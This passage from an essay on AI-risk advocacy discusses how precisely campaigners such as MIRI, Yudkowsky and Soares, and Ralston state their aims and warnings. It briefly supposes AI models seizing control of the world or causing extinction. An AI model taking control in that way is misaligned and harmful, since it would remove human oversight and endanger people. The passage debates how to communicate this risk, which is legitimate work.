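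Readers may be able to work out what a campaign wants. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, a University of Texas page, describes delaying superintelligence everywhere "until alignment has been guaranteed". Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* quotes a footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that also hints at what they want, saying that life from Earth, including superhuman AI minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder".

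Precision also affects whether people believe the warning. MIRI's communications strategy says that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give "the watered-down version" in public. MIRI chose to be blunt because it thinks that audiences notice manipulation and that only the full message would persuade governments to do something as drastic as a halt. The same reasoning applies to what MIRI wants after the halt, because a supporter who learned about its hopes for superintelligence from a critic might start to doubt the rest of what it said, including the parts that were true.

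Overstating the number of deaths carries a similar risk. If campaigners say that a takeover would certainly kill everyone, a critic who shows that AI might spare a few million people will seem to have refuted them, even though the survivors would have lost their world. Ralston (2026) avoids this in *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers, by distinguishing takeover from extinction. He admits that nobody knows whether AI models will seize control or, which he considers worse, cause an "extinction-level event", but he still asks the developers to stop.
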